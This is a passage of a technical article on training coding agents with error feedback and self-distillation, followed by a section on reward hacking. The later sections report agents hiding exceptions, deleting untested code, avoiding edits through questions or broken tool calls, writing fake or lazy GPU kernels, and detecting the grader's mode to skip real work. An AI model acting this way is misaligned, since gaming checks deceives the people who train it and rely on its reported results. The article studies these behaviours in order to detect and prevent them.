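4. Training moves the model's own probabilities, computed without the feedback, towards the teacher's.

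The advantage of a token $v$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the program up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, its advantage is −1.79. If it raises an alternative from 0.2 to 0.7, the alternative's advantage is +1.25. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback asks it to leave out $n$. The teacher's probabilities change mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

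With SDPO, nobody has to decide how to score a compile error relative to a timeout, and the model can still learn from a group in which every program fails. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine very hard problems, training the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. They included only problems that at least one of the methods could solve.

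In ordinary training on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs. Evaluation used the same problems as training, but with all of each problem's tests instead of half, so these scores don't measure performance on new problems.

The error text doesn't account for all of that gain. The teacher can also see a correct program if the model has written one for the same problem, and a shorter comparison separates the two:

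| What the teacher sees | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| A correct program by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Error output alone did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, though GRPO's run was longer. Error output helped when combined with a working solution. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the teacher's advantages into one number per program, which discards the error's location but keeps what the text contributed. This still beat GRPO, but token-by-token advantages did better.

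SDPO depends on a model that can interpret the error message, and it did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A mixture of 90% GRPO advantages and 10% SDPO advantages worked better than SDPO alone on the smallest Qwen3 model, but slightly worse on the 8-billion-parameter one. Hübotter and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work.

Cursor has used a related method on such an agent. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a rollout in which one of hundreds of tool calls is to a tool that doesn't exist. The agent sees a "Tool not found" error and carries on, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. During training, Cursor inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and uses the model's probabilities with the hint as the teacher. It updates the model towards the teacher on that turn only, alongside ordinary reinforcement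 learning on the whole rollout. Cursor gives no comparison with and without the method, so the method's contribution to the finished model is unknown.

### Why self-distillation failed in code repair

Li and colleagues tried self-distillation on their repair agent and got worse results than with GRPO alone. They gave the teacher a hint of about 180 words explaining how to get from the error to the repair. In one version, OPSD, the agent generates rollouts without the hint and the teacher scores its tokens, as in SDPO. In the other, π-Distill, the teacher generates the rollouts and the agent learns from them.

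Starting from the same checkpoint, OPSD reached about 36% correct repairs and π-Distill about 35%, while GRPO stayed at about 48%. With OPSD, the model's choices became almost deterministic, and only about 60% of its file edits succeeded, compared with 81% under GRPO. The π-Distill agent edited nearly as well as the GRPO agent but submitted too soon, after about 12 steps instead of 21.

Li and colleagues blame the level of detail at which the student is trained to match the teacher. A few decisions, such as which edit to make and when to submit, determine the outcome of a long rollout, while most tokens are file paths, formatting and explanation. Matching the teacher on every token dilutes the training signal from those decisions.

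There are other possible reasons, because the experiment differs from SDPO in several ways. One is how the teacher's probabilities entered the training. Li and colleagues measured the gap between teacher and student at each token by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then subtracted the sum from the rollout's reward:

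$$R' = R - \beta \sum_t \text{KL}_t$$

Summing the gaps discarded the information about where the mistake was. It also made the penalty grow with length. With $\beta = 0.02$, as in the OPSD run, and an average gap of 0.01 per token, a rollout of 5,000 tokens would lose 1.0 of reward and one of 10,000 would lose 2.0. That difference equals the gap in reward between a patch that doesn't compile and a correct repair. The effect of length might help explain why π-Distill stopped early, although OPSD had a similar penalty and did not.

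A preliminary run applied the gap token by token and soon diverged, so the sum can't be the whole explanation. But that run used only one strength, and its teacher was the current model. SDPO also diverged eventually with such a teacher, after peaking at 36.1%. It reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start of training, and up to 50.6% with one that changed slowly.

Li and colleagues' agent already had the compiler's error log in its prompt, so the hint added knowledge from the reference repair, which the agent could not have known when it worked alone. The experiment therefore tests learning from a description of the answer more than learning from an error message.

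| | SDPO | Composer 2.5 | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One program per attempt | Long rollouts with tools | Long rollouts with tools |
| Text for the teacher | Error output and the model's own correct program | Hint about one mistake | Hint based on the reference repair |
| Where it applies | Each token separately | The faulty turn | One sum over the whole rollout |
| Result | 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO | No comparison given | 35–36%, against 48% for GRPO |

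*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that existing self-distillation methods adjust each token according to the teacher's probabilities at that point, and can miss the later consequences of an early decision. This weakness could affect long rollouts even with a better teacher. For example, an agent may open the wrong file on its third turn, then take twenty more turns that each seem reasonable on their own. The paper also shows that these methods don't guarantee a higher reward after each update, and proposes an objective that takes later consequences into account.

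Infrastructure faults can also mislead the teacher. If another job used up the machine's memory, the teacher still receives an out-of-memory error and may favour a simpler model, and the student will learn to favour it too. Hübotter and colleagues list misleading feedback among the limits of their method, so a trainer who uses it has to filter out such faults first.

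## How agents exploit the way errors are scored

Training makes a behaviour more likely whenever it earns an above-average reward, even if the designer never wanted it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. Coding agents have exploited the way trainers score failures in several ways, and the fix depends on which part of the scoring was flawed.

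### Hiding an error instead of fixing it

Even blank output can earn CompCoder's reward for compiling. Wang and colleagues note that in code completion, the model can also earn it easily if the code before the gap already compiles on its own.

To discourage such shortcuts, they subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$r'(s,t) = r(s,t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t \mid s)}{\rho(t \mid s)}$$

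Here $t$ is the output for input $s$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and the trained model almost always writes blanks. If the original model wrote blanks one time in a million, the penalty is about 2.8, which exceeds the 2-point difference between compiling and not compiling. If the original model wrote them one time in ten, the penalty is only about 0.5, so the trained model still gains by writing blanks. A drift penalty therefore works best against shortcuts that the original model rarely takes.

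Rewards that look beyond compilation can still pay a program for hiding an error. In Python, a program can wrap a failing step in a block that catches the exception and carries on. It computes nothing new, but it no longer crashes:

| Reward | The program crashes | The same program hides the error |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRL's four values | −0.6 | −0.3, if it then fails a test |
| ML-Agent's change in the metric | −1 | 0, if the metric stays the same |
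| A failure value of −10 on MLE-bench | −10 | 0.5, if it submits constant guesses that score 0.5 |

The table shows the rewards the formulas would give, not how often agents did this. The fallback in the last row may even be good engineering if the program reports using it. Under GRPO, when no attempt in the group succeeds, even a tiny gain in reward is enough to favour hiding the error, because normalisation magnifies small differences in reward.

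A pass/fail reward removes most of this gain, because a program that hides a crash usually still fails its tests. But it doesn't help when the tests never reach the faulty code. Suppose a module has ten functions, and one of the two that the tests never call contains a syntax error. An agent that deletes that function goes from a compile error to a full pass, or from −1 to +1 on CodeRL's scale. The compile-only training run on C and C++ repairs fits this pattern.

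A trainer can make these shortcuts harder by checking that the expected number of tests ran and that the required functions still exist. The sandbox can also log both the exceptions a program catches and those that end it. The trainer shouldn't automatically penalize caught exceptions, since much correct code catches them, but can use the log to choose which programs to read.

### Asking a question instead of editing

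An agent can also protect its reward by not attempting the task. Composer did this by making broken tool calls, which got the whole example discarded. Jackson and colleagues describe a subtler case from the same model, in which the evasive behaviour was reasonable in moderation.

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. The model learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that editing rates had fallen steeply and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour.

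The company wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid hasty edits. But at some point asking another question should become worse than attempting the task, and Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward function kept this from ever happening. They don't describe the quirk or the new reward.

A simple example shows how a reward could restore the balance. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit that the user will keep with probability $p$ earns $2p - 1$ on average, so the question is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 50%. Now suppose the trainer scores the edit that follows the question and charges $c$ for asking. If the answer raises the chance of a good edit from $p$ to $p'$, asking is worthwhile when

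$$(2p' - 1) - c > 2p - 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p' - p > \frac{c}{2}$$

With a penalty of 0.1 per question, asking a question raises the agent's expected reward if the answer increases the chance of success by more than five percentage points. When the request is clear, the answer barely increases that chance, so the agent does better to start work without asking.

This rule needs a record that links the question to the later edit, and it doesn't cover a session that ends with no edit. If such a session still earns 0, an agent with a poor chance of success will end the session without editing rather than try. Pu and colleagues remove this incentive in repository repair with a small penalty for a missing patch.

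### Drifting towards fast programs

Yang and colleagues saw their machine-learning agent move towards programs that finish quickly. On a task that involves predicting which online requests for a free pizza will succeed, the average running time of 128 sampled scripts fell sharply during training. The agent settled on linear logistic regression, a very simple classifier, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods scored higher.

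They trace the drift to the way distributed training gathers its data. Many workers run scripts at the same time, and the learner updates the model as results come in. If the policy chooses script $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the script takes $\Delta t_x$ seconds, they estimate the number of results in a period of $T$ seconds as

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write a script that takes one second and one that takes 100 seconds. In 1,000 seconds, the formula gives 500 results for the fast script and five for the slow one. If the fast script's advantage is +0.1 and the slow one's is +2, the total push is 50 for the fast script and 10 for the slow one, so training favours the fast script even though the slow one's advantage is 20 times larger.

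Waiting for every script to finish before each update would avoid the problem but leave many workers idle. Yang and colleagues instead multiply each update by the running time of the script:

$$\Delta t_k \cdot \hat A(s_k, a_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The running times now cancel. In the example, the totals become 50 for the fast script and 1,000 for the slow one, which restores the 20 to 1 ratio. In practice, each running time is divided by the batch average so a very slow script doesn't cause an excessively large update.

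The estimate of $n_x$ treats the policy's probabilities as shares of the workers' time, which isn't how most systems work. If each worker draws a new script whenever it finishes the last one, every draw eventually produces one result, so results from fast and slow scripts arrive about as often as the policy samples those scripts. Any lasting bias must then come from something else, such as slow scripts timing out or their results arriving too late for the learner to use. In a system that loses few results this way, weighting by the full running time would over-correct and favour slow scripts.

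The experiment suggests that the sampling bias was at most part of the problem. With the weights, the agent found slower but better solutions, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. But average running times still tended to fall during training.

Slow scripts may also fail more often, because they run closer to the time limit and often contain more code that can go wrong. When a failure scores −10, even a small extra risk can outweigh the gain from a better script. Yang and colleagues' full method eventually scored 0.663 on the pizza task. For an agent that already had a reliable script scoring 0.64, trying for 0.663 would raise the average reward only if the risk of failure were below about 0.2%.

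Duration weighting could make this part of the problem worse. Scripts that time out run the longest, so if the trainer applies the formula to failures too, their negative advantages get the largest weights. A trainer could avoid this by weighting only the scripts that finish, or by using a milder failure value. Whether fast scripts are a fault depends on the goal. Tian and Yang, for example, deliberately penalize their agents for running time.

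### Kernels that do none of the work

The clearest measurements of reward hacking in this area come from tasks where models write GPU kernels. In the usual task, the model receives a program written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must rewrite it with Triton kernels. The grader runs both versions on test inputs and compares the outputs, so a model can pass by returning ordinary PyTorch code.

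Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOTRITON*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 otherwise. They added a rule that the program must also look like Triton code. To measure the effect, they counted the outputs without the marker that declares a Triton kernel:

| Model | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
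| Original model | 66 | 10 |
| After supervised training | 4 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning, tests only | 18 | 25 |
| After reinforcement learning, tests and rule | 5 | 6 |

Supervised training had almost removed the shortcut, but reinforcement learning with tests alone brought it back, even though the training objective included a drift penalty. With the rule in place, the counts stayed close to their levels before reinforcement learning.

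These counts depend on the same marker that the rule checks for, so they can't be used to detect programs that declare a kernel but never call it. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes writes such programs. In a run that skipped supervised training, the reward rose clearly while most outputs contained such a fake kernel.

*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter checks. One script looks for the marker, and another confirms that the code calls its kernels and flags any reliance on PyTorch for the computation. A language model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, then judges whether the kernels do the required work. Its instructions rule out kernels that only copy their input or that skip a necessary step, such as computing the mean in a normalisation. Code that fails any check gets no reward for correctness or speed.

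They also scored several finished models with and without the check on what the kernels do. KernelBench's Level 1 has single operations and Level 2 has short sequences of operations. The figures give the share of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts was correct:

| Model | Level 1, without the check | Level 1, with it | Level 2, without the check | Level 2, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
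| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

On Level 1, the check lowers AutoTriton's score by 30 points and TritonRL's by three. On Level 2, AutoTriton's score falls to almost zero and TritonRL's falls by 54 points. Because the comparison changes only the scoring, it shows how much a weak check overstates a model's ability but not how much a strong check improves training. The untrained model's drop from 56% to 0% also shows that a model can take the shortcut before any reinforcement learning.

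AutoTriton was trained from Seed-Coder, a model that wrote at least one valid kernel for 49% of the Level 2 tasks. That figure fell to 11% after AutoTriton's training, but rose to 86% when Woo and colleagues trained Seed-Coder with their own method. The two methods also differ in their data and in how they assign credit, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

A model may learn the shortcut from its supervised training examples, before reinforcement learning begins. Woo and colleagues found a program in KernelBook, a public collection of Triton code, that calls existing library code for a convolution and uses Triton only to add a constant to each channel. PyTorch's compiler generated the program, and AutoTriton used the same compiler to produce part of its supervised data.

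A strict check makes successes rarer, which again leaves some groups of attempts with nothing for the model to learn from. When Woo and colleagues trained a model only on Level 2 tasks, it solved 16% of them, compared with 23% of the same tasks when they trained it only on Level 1. They suggest that rewards on the harder tasks were too sparse.

### Checking what runs

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, criticise the use of a language model as judge as imprecise and check execution instead. Their reward for a correct program is

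$$1 + \min\left(\frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},\ 3\right)$$

where the two times are those of the PyTorch original and the new program. An incorrect program earns 0. A copy of the original is correct and equally fast, so it would earn 2 out of a possible 4. A genuine kernel that is 1.2 times as fast earns 2.2, which means that an agent able to submit a copy should attempt the kernel only if its chance of success is above 91%.

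Their system records which Triton kernels actually run and marks a program as incorrect if none of its kernels do. It runs each program in both of PyTorch's modes, one for training a model and one for using it. This matters because one program checked its mode and skipped the real computation in the mode that the grader timed.

Without this check, an 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. With it, a 14-billion-parameter model's share of hacked outputs on Level 2 fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. On Level 1, the trained model hacked in 1.7% of cases, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton.

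That 10% is much lower than the 30-point drop that Woo and colleagues found for AutoTriton on the same level. One figure counts outputs and the other counts tasks solved in ten attempts, but the two teams also draw the line in different places. Going by their descriptions, the checks would treat four typical programs as follows, assuming that each gives the right output:

| Program | AutoTriton's rule | TritonRL's checks | Dr. Kernel's check |
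|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch code with no kernel | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Declares a kernel but never calls it | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Runs a kernel that only copies data | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Runs a kernel for a simple step and leaves a convolution to PyTorch | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The last program isn't clearly a cheat. PyTorch hands convolutions to libraries that specialists have tuned for years, and Liu, Xu and colleagues note that their small models couldn't match those libraries. An engineer who wanted the fastest program might also leave the convolution alone. The program fails if the task is to write every operation in Triton, but it may be a sensible first step if the task is to make the code faster.

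### Kernels that do too little of the work

Once copies earned nothing, another safe option for the agent was to replace a trivial operation and leave the rest in PyTorch. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. Such a program runs at about the original speed and still earns a reward of about 2, the same as a copy earned before the check.

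The effect appeared during training, when the share of correct programs at least as fast as the original kept rising but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps.

Liu, Xu and colleagues considered two explanations for why the share of programs that were 1.2 times as fast stopped rising. The first was unstable training, caused by small differences between the software that generates the programs and the software that updates the model. Correcting for those differences made training smoother, but the share still levelled off at about the same point. The second was the reward itself, so they added the fraction of GPU time spent in the new kernels to the reward of each correct program. A lazy program still earns about 2.00, while one that is 1.2 times as fast and spends 86% of its GPU time in new kernels earns about 3.06. The chance of success needed to make the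 faster program worth attempting therefore falls from 91% to 65%.

A bonus for time spent in new kernels might seem to invite slow kernels. Let $R$ be the running time of the original program, $O$ the time taken by the parts the agent left alone and $k$ the time taken by the new kernels. If GPU time makes up the whole running time, the speedup and the bonus add up to

$$\frac{R}{O+k} + \frac{k}{O+k} = 1 + \frac{R-O}{O+k}$$

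Since $O$ is smaller than $R$, the total falls as $k$ grows and a slower kernel earns less, unless the program is more than three times as fast as the original. Above that speed, the cap keeps the loss of speed from lowering the reward, and the bonus still rises.

They also discard most lazy programs before the update. They drop every program whose kernels take up less than 30% of GPU time and keep every one above 40%, and the chance of keeping a program rises evenly in between. A sharp cutoff at 30% did worse than this gradual one. Together, the bonus and the filter substantially raised the share of programs that ran at least 1.2 times as fast. After the full training procedure, the 8-billion-parameter model reached that speed on 20.0% of Level 2 attempts, up from 5.6% after supervised training.

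### What to monitor during training

None of these shortcuts lowers the reward, so a trainer who watches only the reward curve will see apparent progress. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about simulated training, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. The measurements below can reveal a problem earlier, although each warning sign also has a possible harmless explanation.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
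|---|---|---|
| Rate of each type of failure | Crashes fall, wrong answers rise by as much, and passes stay level | Code that used to crash now gets further |
| Reward and a held-out measure | The reward keeps rising after the held-out measure levels off | The held-out tasks are harder |
| Share of rollouts masked | It grows on tasks the agent usually fails | Hard tasks run longer and meet more faults |
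| Share of rollouts with no edit or submission | It grows on clear requests | More of the requests need only an answer |
| Running time and mix of actions | Running time collapses, or one action crowds out the others | The agent has become more efficient |

When one failure rate falls, it helps to check which other outcomes became more common. If crashes fall from 30% of rollouts to 10% while passes stay at 40%, wrong answers must have risen by 20 points. The agent may have started to suppress exceptions, or it may have fixed one bug and then hit another. Reading 20 or 30 of the new wrong answers should usually be enough to tell which.

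The held-out measure should use different tasks from the reward and also be stricter. One way is to regrade a sample of each checkpoint's outputs with a resource-intensive check, as Woo and colleagues did with finished models, and plot the gap between the two scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues used a harder baseline instead. Their 14-billion-parameter model's original speedups on Level 2 were real, but the share of its programs that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline fell from 25.6% to 1.9% when the baseline was PyTorch code optimised by PyTorch's own compiler.

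A measure can also improve because the agent avoids hard cases. Cursor reports that users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits in an A/B test of a new version against the old one. If such a figure is calculated per edit, it will rise when the agent edits only where success is likely, so the trainer also needs to track how often the agent edits.

How often an agent takes each action can reveal a shortcut that a list of failures would miss. In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a student report from Stanford, Wheeler and Lofwall trained a small network to decide what a fixed code-writing model should do next. With a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps, the system solved none of the held-out problems in any of five runs. It spent 31% of its actions running tests, compared with 8% for a version whose reward took costs into account, and chose to finish 4%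 of the time instead of 19%. Its average attempt lasted 14.5 steps instead of 5.2. This suggests that the network earned more reward by continuing than by finishing.

Small changes in these rates are often noise. If the true masking rate is 5%, the rate measured in a batch of 256 independent rollouts has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Rollouts of the same task tend to fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Averages over ten or more batches are safer to act on than a jump in one batch.

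A measure also loses its value as a warning once it becomes part of the reward. After AutoTriton began to reward the kernel marker, its count of missing markers stayed low even though fake kernels continued to pass. The trainer should therefore keep at least one check out of the reward, and choose a new one if that check is later added to the reward.
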